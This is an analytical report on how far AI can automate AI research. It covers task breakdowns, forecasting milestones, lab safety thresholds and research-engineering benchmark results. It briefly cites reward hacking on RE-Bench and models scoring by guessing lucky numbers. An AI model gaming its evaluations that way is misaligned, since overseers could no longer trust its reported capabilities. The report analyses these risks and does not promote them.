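# Which abilities AI needs to improve AI research, and what capability trends can forecast about them

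## What would it mean for AI to improve AI research by itself?

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems design and build better AI systems, which then do the same, with little or no human work. No company has achieved this, but AI systems already write most of the code at some of the companies that develop them, and they do a growing share of the research. How far this can go depends on which abilities AI research requires and how quickly AI systems are gaining them. Researchers estimate this speed by testing each new model, plotting the scores over time and extending the curve.

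### How companies build a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day. Current ones, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 or Anthropic's Claude, are large language models. These are neural networks whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, rather than on rules written by a programmer. Companies set the weights in two stages of training.

Training begins with pretraining, in which the network receives a huge quantity of text and repeatedly predicts the next fragment. After each prediction, the training software adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct fragment more probable. The pretraining loss measures how badly the network predicts, so lower is better. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, treats it in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) as a measure of how well the raw model compresses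 text. He values the loss as a research tool partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be when pretraining ends.

A model fresh from pretraining can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader (often another program) scores the attempts, and training makes the behaviour that scored well more likely. Kaplan writes that models learn at this stage to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful and honest assistants.

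Someone has to build those tasks. The blog post *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) gives the example of a cross-border company buyout. A data firm hires an expert in such deals, who designs a simulated workplace with documents, spreadsheets and criteria for success. AI companies buy thousands of environments like this. AI agents, which are models that act on a computer over many steps without waiting for instructions, could now take over parts of this work, such as interviewing the expert.

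Both stages of training improve through the same cycle. A researcher has an idea, perhaps a change to the network's structure or a better way of cleaning the data. Someone writes the code to try it and runs an experiment, usually on a small model first. They then analyse the results and decide whether to drop the idea, test it at larger scale, or put it into the next big training run. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) adds other steps, such as writing the tests that judge a model and catching bugs or unsafe behaviour during training. A failure at any step can hold up the rest.

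Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, a newsletter essay from early 2026, describes AI research as mainly a "grinding pursuit" of small gains, with the search for whole new approaches much rarer. Researchers call the sum of these gains algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in method that give the same capability with less computing power. The essay cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that one company's gains of this kind come to about 400% a year.

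### Three meanings of self-improvement

Writers use the phrase "recursive self-improvement" for three different situations.

In the mildest case, AI helps researchers by writing code, monitoring training runs and tracking down bugs, while people decide what to try and which results to believe. The usual measure of this help is uplift, which is how many times more work a researcher gets done with AI than without it.

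A company could go further and automate the research completely, so that AI also picks the questions and judges the answers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) uses the term only for a system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor".

In the most dramatic sense, AI improving AI research by itself would mean that each generation of AI produces the next one faster than its predecessor produced it, so progress keeps accelerating.

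Even people who follow the subject closely mix up these meanings. *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* (Linch, 2026) places the world in the "early-to-middle stages" of recursive self-improvement, citing an estimate by the evaluation group METR that capabilities at Anthropic now improve about twice as fast as before. Five months earlier, Anthropic had concluded "We are not there yet". Rapid change during the year explains some of the difference, but most of it comes from different definitions. Linch counts any AI that speeds up work on the next AI, while Anthropic means a system that could do the whole job alone. Anthropic's answer is correct under the strict definition, which requires AI to do nearly all the research and the cycle to repeat, but doesn't specify how fast AI would improve.

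AI can speed up research without causing runaway progress. Suppose a company's researchers find ten useful improvements a year, and an AI assistant doubles that to twenty. With the same assistant, they find twenty again the next year, so progress is faster than before but not accelerating. For the pace to keep rising, each year's improvements have to produce a better assistant, and its benefit has to more than offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. If the next assistant makes researchers 25% faster, but the same effort yields 20% fewer ideas because the remaining ones are harder to find, they still find twenty improvements (20 × 1.25 × 0.8). If ideas keep getting harder to find at that rate, the pace rises only when each new assistant adds more than a 25% speedup, and falls when it adds less.

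We can't tell which way this goes from the assistant's usefulness alone. Hyperdimensional makes a similar point about the size of the first step. If automated researchers multiply a company's workforce by ten and the gains grow in line with headcount, Amodei's 400% a year becomes 4000%. The essay calls this unlikely, because human researchers may already have been finding most of what was practical to use. In that case the figure might double to 800%, or rise by a fifth to 480%. Computing power is a further limit, because ten times as many researchers would have to share the same chips for experiments.

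Even complete automation of AI research would not guarantee that progress accelerates. The AI theorist J. S. Hall supposes that humans can, given enough time, create an artificial mind equal to their own. That mind could then create another of the same level. It does not follow that either of them could keep improving itself without limit.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, divides the path into even more steps: delegating tasks, automating tasks, automating a whole process, faster progress, recursive self-improvement, and intelligence explosion. He argues that none of these steps amounts to the next. His main evidence comes from software companies, many of which now let AI write nearly all their code. They ship products moderately faster, but they still need their engineers, and it remains unclear how much their users have gained. Narayanan grants that AI research may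 not follow this precedent. One reason for caution is that AI companies, unlike most software companies, sell a product that makes their own engineers better at building the next version.

### From a program that rewrites itself to an automated company

The idea is much older than the technology. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" (reprinted in History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*). Around 2000, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that the process could start with a "seed AI", a program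 able to understand and rewrite its own source code. Yudkowsky (2001) devoted a section of *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* to it. The seed could be crude because, as Yudkowsky (2002) argued in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, an AI with any intelligence at all can use it to build more. As late as 2015, the literature still pictured a program working on itself, as in Yampolskiy's (2015) survey of the field, *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*.

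Language models do not fit this picture well, because their abilities sit in billions of weights that nobody wrote and nobody can simply edit into something smarter. To get a better model, someone has to train one, which takes chips, data, a lot of code and months of experiments. So the system that might come to improve itself today is a company's whole research process, with AI agents in place of the staff.

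This matters for forecasting because a process with many parts can get stuck at any of them, however fast the others become, and because automation can arrive one part at a time. Anthropic describes its own coding as having changed in stages. People wrote all the code until 2023, then pasted in snippets from chatbots, then let agents edit whole files, and now hand over hours of work to agents that delegate to other agents. Hyperdimensional expects no single recognisable moment when AI research becomes automated, and expects most of the change to happen out of public view, so outsiders depend on measurements.

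### Benchmarks, curves and the reasons for forecasting

The most common way to measure AI capabilities is with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks scored in a fixed way so that different models can be compared. SWE-bench, for example, gives a model the code of a real software project and a real bug report, and the model has to fix the bug and pass the project's own tests. According to Anthropic, models went from scoring in the low single digits to saturating this benchmark in two years. A benchmark is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. The practical maximum is often below 100%, because some questions are ambiguous or have wrong answers in the key.

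Extrapolating a trend means fitting a curve to past results over time and extending it beyond the last point. Anthropic does this with the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. Length is measured in hours of a skilled person's work. In March 2024 the company's best model managed software tasks of about four minutes. A year later the figure was an hour and a half, and a year after that, twelve hours. Anthropic puts the recent doubling time at roughly four months, compared with seven months in an earlier period. If the horizon keeps doubling every four months, it will grow from twelve hours to 96 in a year, or nearly two and a half working weeks. If it goes back to doubling every seven months, it will reach about 39 hours, which is roughly one working week and less than half the other forecast.

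Extending a curve assumes that whatever drove it will continue. Anthropic concedes that its exponential curves may turn out to be S-curves, which look exponential at first and then flatten. It considers this unlikely because no curve it measures has bent so far. That is weaker evidence than it seems, since the early part of an S-curve doesn't flatten either. Extending a curve also assumes that the benchmark's tasks resemble the work one cares about. Anthropic writes that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development.

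People forecast despite these problems because the possible responses take time to prepare. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a voluntary safety framework that sets capability thresholds for stronger safeguards. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants governments to make these frameworks mandatory and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become commonplace. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* notes that more than 1,350 employees of frontier AI companies have signed a statement asking for an international effort to build tools for managing the speed of AI development. Such tools could be slow to build. Anthropic points out that the verification regimes behind arms-control treaties took decades, and that a credible pause must also specify in advance what would trigger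 it.

How much a measure to slow AI development achieves also depends on the forecast. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower gains in capability so that work on the risks could keep up. At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) committed Anthropic, on a trial basis, to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. The law Amodei proposes would require 60 to 90 days, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026). The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He assumes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of self-improvement from the capability levels he fears, which he calls optimistic. The waits would then total twelve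 weeks.

### Where the companies say they stand

In an autumn 2025 livestream covered by The Information, OpenAI's Pachocki predicted that the company would have AI at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and a more advanced AI researcher by March 2028. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had met the first goal. It defines an "automated research intern" as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

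Work done "under human direction" can involve very different amounts of human help. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that in November OpenAI's agents were finishing just under half of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided. Kahn says the AI researcher due in 2028 would set its own research questions and need less supervision. OpenAI still intends people to supervise it, so building it would not in itself amount to recursive self-improvement in the strict sense. The company says it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

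Anthropic has not publicly set a comparable date. It holds that full self-improvement has not arrived and is not inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions are ready for. In September it estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Narayanan observes that the highest level on Anthropic's scale of automation still stood at 0%. In June, Anthropic said that Claude could match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but lagged far behind them in judging which goals to pursue.

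## Which abilities does AI research demand?

Economists who study automation usually break a job into tasks and ask which of them a machine can do. Their standard source for the United States is O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 occupations. It is too coarse for AI research. The first task listed under the nearest entry, "Computer and Information Research Scientists", is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving computer hardware and software, which covers nearly everything an AI engineer does.

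In June 2026, Denain, Kwon and Ho of Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, proposed a finer breakdown. Their *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* divides the work of a frontier AI company into six phases and more than sixty tasks. They compiled the list from earlier literature and their own brainstorming, and they call it a first attempt. Epoch AI adds that it represents their views rather than the organisation's. They worry about "streetlighting", the habit of extrapolating whatever is easiest to measure. When a benchmark score rises, a forecaster can use the task list to check which parts of the job the improvement covers.

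### The six phases

The phase descriptions below follow OpenAI, which has adopted the scheme for its own measurements. The examples come from Epoch and from Anthropic's accounts of its own work.

| Phase | What it covers | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | Whether to scale up a new recipe for the later stages of training |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering plans | Working out how a weaker model could supervise a stronger one |
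| Build | Code and datasets | Rewriting a training program so that it runs faster |
| Run | Training and test runs, hardware, serving models to users | Noticing that a training run has gone wrong and restoring it |
| Analyze | Experiments, models, deployment, outside work | Finding out why a model scored badly on a benchmark |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | Writing a memo on the main results |

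Each phase is divided into smaller tasks. Run, for instance, has separate tasks for monitoring a run, keeping large clusters of chips healthy, and keeping the service that answers users stable. Tasks were split whenever AI seemed likely to automate their parts at very different times. The aim was also to divide work more finely where it calls for taste, because people disagree about how soon AI will acquire it.

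They then rated how far current AI automates each task, on a scale from 0 to 5. A 0 means AI adds nothing. At 3, AI does large parts of the work, while a person makes the decisions and combines the parts. At 4, it completes most of the task from a high-level request, and a person supervises, corrects and approves. At 5, it needs little or no human involvement. They admit that their ratings are quite subjective.

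More fundamentally, the list describes how people do AI research today, and AI agents might make progress in very different ways. They might not need memos, for example, if they can share findings some other way. Also, no one knows exactly which of the sixty tasks AI would have to take over before progress sped up dramatically.

### Where OpenAI's agents spend their effort

OpenAI used Epoch's scheme to categorize the output of its coding agents, measured in tokens (the fragments of text a model produces). Code for research and infrastructure dominated in January 2026. By August, output had grown in every category, notably in technical help and run monitoring, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction.

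Token counts are a poor guide to who makes the decisions, though. Writing new software takes thousands of tokens while ordering a project cancelled takes a sentence, so planning could account for a small share of tokens even at a company whose agents did a lot of it. OpenAI's statement about its own practice is better evidence. In September it wrote that people still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

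The growth in technical help from AI is also reflected in how often OpenAI staff ask colleagues for help. Several teams held office hours for colleagues whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped its sessions. Posts also fell in one of the main channels where researchers ask other teams for support, and as far as OpenAI knows, the questions did not move to another channel run by people.

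### The abilities behind the phases

Coding is the most obvious ability on the list. Build consists largely of coding, and Run and Analyze need it for the scripts that launch experiments and process the results. The researchers interviewed for Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024) thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas, and they expected near-term automation to focus on coding. That forecast has held up well. Six of the eight participants also thought that an AI able to solve the engineering tests of the time unaided would automate a substantial fraction of their working hours. In their experience, implementing a hypothesis takes much longer than forming one.

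A research project is longer and messier than most coding tests. An agent has to keep track of its goal, its earlier findings and its unfinished work, possibly for days. Epoch's task list contrasts adjusting a small language model with coordinating five projects at once, across a million lines of code and without a clear criterion for success. Build requires this kind of coherence whenever the system is large, and Run requires it because the agent has to monitor a big training run until it ends.

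Longer tasks demand more reliability, even from an agent that stays on track. If a job has 100 steps, an error at any step ruins the result, and the agent gets each step right 99% of the time, it will complete the job correctly only about 37% of the time (0.99^100). At 99.9% per step, it will succeed about 90% of the time. Real agents notice and repair some of their errors, so this example overstates the problem. Unreliability hurts Build and Run most. For example, a bug in the code that scores experiments corrupts every comparison that depends on it.

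Debugging a large system is a separate skill from writing code. Anthropic describes a routine software upgrade that started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude little more than some text and access to the computing cluster. Claude worked through the running jobs, testing one setting at a time, until it had isolated a single obscure debugging flag. It then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic says it would normally take two to three days. Very little of this work was writing code. The difficulty was finding one bad setting among a great many, which is typical of problems in the Run phase.

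The Analyze phase depends on reading results correctly, which is hard partly because a useless change can seem to help by chance. Suppose a team tries 20 changes to a model, none of which does any good, and accepts any improvement that chance would produce less than one time in twenty. There is a 64% probability that at least one will pass (1 − 0.95²⁰). If the team tries 200 such changes, it should expect about ten to pass. A score can also rise because test questions leaked into the training data. Agents increase the need to read results correctly by making experiments easier to set up. At OpenAI, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, though the company notes that its computing power had also grown a lot. The Communicate phase relies on the same ability, because a well-written memo about a misread experiment will mislead everyone who acts on it.

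More experiments also need more chips. OpenAI expects computing power may become a more important limit as other bottlenecks ease. A researcher with a fixed allotment has to design the smallest experiment that could settle a question, then guess whether a result from a small model will hold for a big one. These tasks fall under Design and Decide. There is rarely much spare computing power. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons in August, the chips allocated to them in the reinforcement learning work it analysed fell by 59% in a week. Increased use by other models offset about 85% of the drop.

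The remaining ability is research taste, Anthropic's term for the judgement to pick out important problems, tell sound results from doubtful ones and abandon an approach that isn't working. Decide needs it most, but Design also needs it, and so does the part of Analyze that involves judging which results to trust. Companies tend to expect it of their senior people. At Anthropic, a new employee might be asked to fix a broken export button and a more experienced one to find out why a network slows down under heavy load, while the most senior staff decide what the team should build next quarter. Agents are weaker at this, and OpenAI's researchers were still criticising their judgement in November, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

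### Must AI do every phase?

Recursive self-improvement in the strict sense requires AI to be able to do every phase of research, or nearly every phase. AI could skip a phase only if it became unnecessary, as the memo might.

Merely speeding up research is easier, because AI can do most of the work and leave the rest to people. How much this helps depends on what remains. A rule from computing called Amdahl's law gives the basic arithmetic. If AI takes over a fraction *p* of the work and does it *s* times as fast, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

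1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

If AI does 90% of a job ten times as fast, the whole job goes 5.3 times as fast. Even if AI did its part instantly, the job would go only ten times as fast, because humans would still take as long as before to do the remaining 10%. Anthropic ran into this limit when Claude began producing much more code and human review of it became a bottleneck.

Amdahl's law assumes that every step remains necessary and that none can make up for another. Research may not always fit these assumptions. If experiments take little enough time and compute, a researcher who is mediocre at choosing them can try everything and keep whatever works. Choosing well matters much more when each experiment ties up thousands of chips for a month. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Jones (2025) treats the speedup AI brings to a field as depending on the share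 of research tasks it performs, its productivity at them, and how strongly bottlenecks limit progress.

Anthropic argues that the work left to people need not slow AI research much. In its account, AI rarely advances through sudden insights. Insights like the Transformer, the network design that all current frontier models use, arrive years apart. In between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is already good at that kind of work. Anthropic concludes that much of what advances the frontier can be automated. Even if Claude never acquires good research taste, people could spend most of their time setting directions, which is a small fraction of the work, and each of them would steer far more research than before.

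If that fraction is 5%, a researcher who used to spend one hour in twenty choosing directions could spend all their time on it and direct twenty times as much work. But progress would rise twentyfold only if the additional projects were as promising as the first and there were enough chips to run them. Anthropic says its staff already have far more new ideas and initiatives than the company can pursue.

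Anthropic itself raises the objection that choosing problems matters more than everything else combined. Big ideas are rare but can matter a great deal. Years of incremental work, for example, have built on the Transformer. This objection is a serious problem for the idea that AI could take over AI research entirely, but less so for the claim that AI can speed it up, because people could keep supplying the rare big ideas while agents did the rest.

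I find a different weakness more troubling for Anthropic's argument.

Incremental work also requires judgement. Someone has to decide what to scale up, which failure to investigate and which fix to keep, and Anthropic describes day-to-day research as largely a chain of such decisions. An AI without taste would therefore do incremental work badly too. Anthropic responds that taste may be another capability that AI lacks for a while and then acquires, as happened with explaining jokes, but it grants that nobody knows whether today's training methods can produce taste.

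This dispute also affects how to read the companies' own figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude leads 26% of the company's AI research, the figure mentioned earlier, up from under 1% in February. "Leads" means roughly the same as level 4 on Epoch's scale. The Rundown AI notes that the index relies partly on ratings generated by Claude and weights each task by the human working time it takes. Choosing a direction takes little time, so it gets little weight. If choosing problems matters most, the index could pass 90% while humans still do that part of the work.

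### The milestones forecasters use

Forecasters need events they can put a date on, so they have turned these abilities into milestones. The best-known set comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, and from its successor, the AI Futures Model.

The first milestone in *AI 2027* is the superhuman coder, an AI that can do the coding involved in AI research at 30 times the speed of the company's best engineer. Using 5% of its computing power, the company must also be able to run 30 times as many copies as it has research engineers. The definition covers implementing experiments but not having the ideas or setting priorities. It therefore requires coding ability, reliability and coherence over long tasks, and efficient use of computing power, but very little taste. The AI Futures Model starts with a similar milestone, the automated coder, which can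 do all the coding at a leading AI project and replace its entire coding staff.

The next milestone is the superhuman AI researcher, which can do the job of the best human AI researcher, but faster and cheaply enough to run in many copies. It must be capable of all six of Epoch's phases. Since the coder can already implement experiments, the researcher's main additional ability is research taste, and a forecaster who thinks taste is hard to train will expect a long gap between the two milestones.

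A later milestone is the superintelligent AI researcher, which would be vastly better at AI research than any human. The AI Futures Model also includes a "top-expert-dominating" AI, which is at least as good as the leading human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and finally artificial superintelligence, which is far better than those experts at these tasks. Reaching the last two depends on AI systems that are good at AI research also becoming good at other cognitive work, such as law and medicine.

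### The thresholds companies set

AI companies set their own thresholds in their safety frameworks. The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (the version effective 8 July 2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025). Some thresholds depend on what an AI system can do, and others on the effect it has had.

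| Level | Ability | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, automated R&D | Models could fully replace all the company's research scientists and engineers, at a cost within a factor of five | AI progress at double the earlier rate, plausibly owing in large part to automation |
| OpenAI, High | None | As much help as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 |
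| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research-scientist agent | A new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | None | Use of AI has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at comparable cost | None |

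Where a row has two entries, meeting either one is enough. OpenAI requires sufficient safeguards before deployment for a model that reaches High, and also during development for one that reaches Critical. These levels may change, because Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August.

Under Anthropic's effect test, doubling the rate of progress means making as much progress in one year as the earlier pace would have brought in two. In the policy's example, a normal year triples both computing power and the efficiency of methods, for a ninefold increase overall. A company moving at double the rate would therefore see an increase of 9 × 9, or 81-fold, in one year, not 18-fold. Making researchers twice as productive would not necessarily double the rate of progress, since doubling the inputs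 to research need not double its results.

Anthropic measures the doubling against both the rate it would expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. An expected doubling can count as well as an observed one. The doubling must plausibly be caused by automation rather than, say, more staff or chips, and the trend must look likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Anthropic clarified the definition in April after readers pointed out that the wording was unclear.

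These details now matter because the measured pace is near the threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put the pace at 1.9 times the historical rate on clearly defined tasks, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

OpenAI's Critical level requires a much larger speedup, and the essay *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that the company would reach it too late. The effect test would apply only after "several months" at five times the 2024 pace, and seven months at that pace bring almost three years' worth of progress. The essay also objects that OpenAI doesn't explain how to tell when one generation of improvement equals another. This is a fair criticism of the effect test, though the ability test could apply sooner if OpenAI had a good way of recognising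 a superhuman research scientist.

The essay proposes a simpler rule that would have a company halt when an independent body finds that METR's 50% time horizon has passed two months. This rule would trigger earlier and be easier to check, but it would make the decision depend on the kind of benchmark that Epoch researchers criticise for missing many of the tasks and complexities of research.

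## How well does AI carry out research tasks that people define?

Much of the Build phase, and parts of Run and Analyze, consist of tasks that one person can specify and hand to another. Current AI systems are very good at these tasks when success is clearly measured, and they have saturated, or nearly saturated, several tests of them. They do less well at training other AI models, but their scores there are also rising fast.

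### How a research-engineering test works

To test whether an AI agent can do the work of a research engineer, an evaluator needs a goal with a clear measure of improvement, such as making a program faster. The agent usually gets a working but mediocre starting program, limited time and computing power, and a script that scores each attempt. Skilled people attempt the same task under similar conditions to provide a human baseline.

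Evaluators also need a scaffold, the software that passes a model's commands to a computer and returns the results. A poor scaffold can make a good model look weak, so evaluators adjust it to get the best performance they can, a process called elicitation.

RE-Bench, which METR published in 2024, has seven such tasks. In one, the agent receives a script that finetunes a language model (trains an existing model further on new data). The agent has to make the script run as fast as possible on four H100s, a common AI chip. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, a software engineer's write-up of rerunning the task as a one-week course project, describes the rules. The script must still read its training data from a given file, train the model and save the finished weights. The agent may change anything in its working folder but may not download new software.

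The score is the logarithm of the running time in seconds, so lower is better. Cutting the time by a given proportion always improves the score by the same amount, so going from 400 seconds to 200 improves it as much as going from 200 to 100.

The scoring program also compares the new weights with those of a reference model, because a fast script that produced a different model would be useless. It adds up the absolute differences between the weights, and the attempt counts only if the total is below 5.3.

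To do well without cheating, the agent has to find waste in the script. For example, it might turn off activation checkpointing, which saves memory by calculating some intermediate results twice. If the chips have memory to spare, turning it off saves time and leaves the weights almost unchanged. The agent makes a change, runs the script, looks at the score and tries again.

### Humans against AI on RE-Bench

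METR recruited 61 experts, who made 71 eight-hour attempts and could use AI assistants, according to METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025). They averaged 0.64 on a scale where the starting program gets 0 and a strong reference solution gets 1.

Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2025) reports that in 2024, the best AI systems scored four times as high as human experts on research tasks when the time limit was two hours per task. The experts scored twice as high as the AI systems when the limit was 32 hours.

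METR simulated the 32-hour expert attempts by taking the best of four eight-hour runs by different experts. It simulated longer agent attempts the same way. For example, an eight-hour result for the model DeepSeek-V3 was the best of sixteen half-hour runs.

Retrying like this helps a lot when a script can identify the best result. If a single run has a 20% chance of finding a good solution, at least one of sixteen runs will find it 97% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁶). METR left one of the seven tasks out of its DeepSeek test partly because models often did well on it by guessing lucky numbers. The human scores may also be too low. METR asked the experts for a good result after two hours and the best possible one after eight, and it suspects that pursuing both goals may have hurt both results.

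Newer models have nearly reached the test's maximum score. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* collects pass-or-fail results from METR's public records. The later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of late 2024, passed 9% of its runs. OpenAI's o3 passed 19%, GPT-5 38%, Claude Opus 4.5 62%, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, 97%. Because the test has only seven tasks, solving one more can add about 14 percentage points, so we should expect large jumps between similar models. The percentages also use a different scale from the 2024 comparison, and they don't measure how many hours of expert work a model now matches.

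### Reproducing papers and entering competitions

Researchers often begin by checking that they can reproduce someone else's result. In CORE-Bench, an AI agent receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to install the necessary software, rerun the experiments and answer questions about the output. In September 2024, the best agent scored about 21.5% on the hardest tasks. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reports in *Automating AI Research* that an agent using Claude Opus 4.5 reached 95.5% fifteen months later.

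Better models account for only part of that rise. According to the official leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, Opus 4.5 did far better with a scaffold based on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, than with the one the benchmark's team had been using. The team also corrected some grading errors by hand before declaring the benchmark solved. Some of the final jump was therefore ability that earlier testing had missed.

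PaperBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is much harder because the agent has to reproduce the findings of 20 machine-learning papers without being given their code. It has to write all the code itself and run the experiments. An AI grader marks the work against detailed checklists that OpenAI developed with the papers' authors. At release, the best agent earned 21% of the marks.

OpenAI's MLE-bench uses 75 past contests from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model from a given dataset. An AI agent succeeds at a contest if its entry would have earned a medal against the original human contestants. According to Clark, the best success rate rose from 16.9% in October 2024 to 64.4% in February 2026. Kaggle contests test real machine-learning skill, but the organisers have already collected the data and chosen what to measure, and that work can be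 a large part of a research project.

### Speeding up a small training program

Anthropic runs the same test on every model it releases. Claude receives code that trains a small language model using only a CPU, and must make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the correctness checks. Clark lists the average results.

| Model | Date | Speedup over the starting code |
|---|---|---|
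| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2.9× |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16.5× |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 30× |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 52× |

Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a 4× speedup. The speedup doubled about every 2.6 months over this period. This growth can't continue for long, because training the model takes a certain amount of arithmetic and the processor can do only so much per second.

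Claude's program ran 52 times faster than the one it was given, but this doesn't mean that research became 52 times faster. The speedup depends heavily on how slow the original program was. Engineers have spent years tuning the programs that train frontier models, so those programs probably contain far less waste.

Anthropic estimates how long a researcher would need to reach 4×, but not how far the same researcher could get in a week, so the figure doesn't mean that Claude is thirteen times as good as a person. Anthropic calls Claude's performance on this kind of work superhuman. That is plausible for a contest lasting a few hours, but the published figures don't show whether Claude would also outperform a person in a longer one.

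Even a real 52-fold speedup of training code would speed up only part of a project. If a researcher spends 30% of a project waiting for training runs and Claude makes those runs 52 times as fast, Amdahl's law implies that the whole project goes only about 1.4 times as fast, since 1 / (0.7 + 0.3/52) ≈ 1.4. The company would also gain by running more experiments on the same chips, but people or agents would still have to think of and interpret them.

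### Agents that train other models

Some tests come closer to self-improvement by having one AI system train another. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent a small model fresh from pretraining, a benchmark to improve it on, one H100 chip and ten hours. The agent received no training code or data, so it had to find data on the web, choose a method and write the program. The test covered all 28 combinations of four small models and seven benchmarks. The human baseline was the official version of each model, which its developers had trained to follow instructions.

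The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%. The raw models averaged 7.5% and the official versions 51.1%, so the agent closed 36% of the gap between them. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, scored 9.9%.

The first gains are easy because a raw model often knows an answer but gives it in the wrong format. Showing the raw models a few worked examples, without any training, raised their average score to 18.1%. Rank and colleagues expect agents to reach about 30% just by teaching models to follow instructions and format their answers. They think going much further will take harder techniques, such as reinforcement learning or learning from a stronger model's outputs.

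In one attempt, Claude Opus 4.5 had to make a small Google model better at writing short Python functions. It gathered 203,178 training examples and started a training run that needed almost 15 hours, although the task had a ten-hour limit. The run timed out after nearly six hours. With less than four hours left, Claude cut the data to 20,000 examples, trained the model, and found that a missing configuration file was preventing the evaluation. A last round of training raised the score from 0 to 37.3%. The attempt cost $4.62 in model usage. Claude recovered well, but a simple estimate of the running time would have shown that the first training run was too long.

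The agents also rarely tried nonstandard methods. All of them relied mainly on supervised finetuning, which trains a model on examples of good answers. Only Claude models followed this with reinforcement learning, and most of those models did so rarely. Many agents stopped hours before their time ran out.

Scores have since risen. In November, *TrainExplorer* (2026) reported results for newer agents on Qwen3-4B, one of the original four models. The average gives more weight to benchmarks on which official training brought smaller gains.

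| Benchmark | Trained by GPT-5.6 Sol | Trained by Claude Opus 4.8 | Official version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 15.0 | 16.7 | 26.7 |
| Creative writing | 13.6 | 37.2 | 49.2 |
| Function calling | 93.5 | 47.0 | 84.0 |
| Graduate-level science | 30.5 | 27.7 | 33.3 |
| School mathematics | 75.0 | 51.5 | 82.2 |
| Health advice | 27.5 | 32.6 | 29.6 |
| Short Python functions | 56.1 | 29.0 | 70.1 |
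| Weighted average | 36.5 | 30.8 | 44.8 |

The raw Qwen model averaged 4.5, so GPT-5.6 Sol closed 79% of the gap. This isn't strictly comparable with the 36% from March, because that figure covered all four models, but the improvement looks substantial. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released stronger models since these two.

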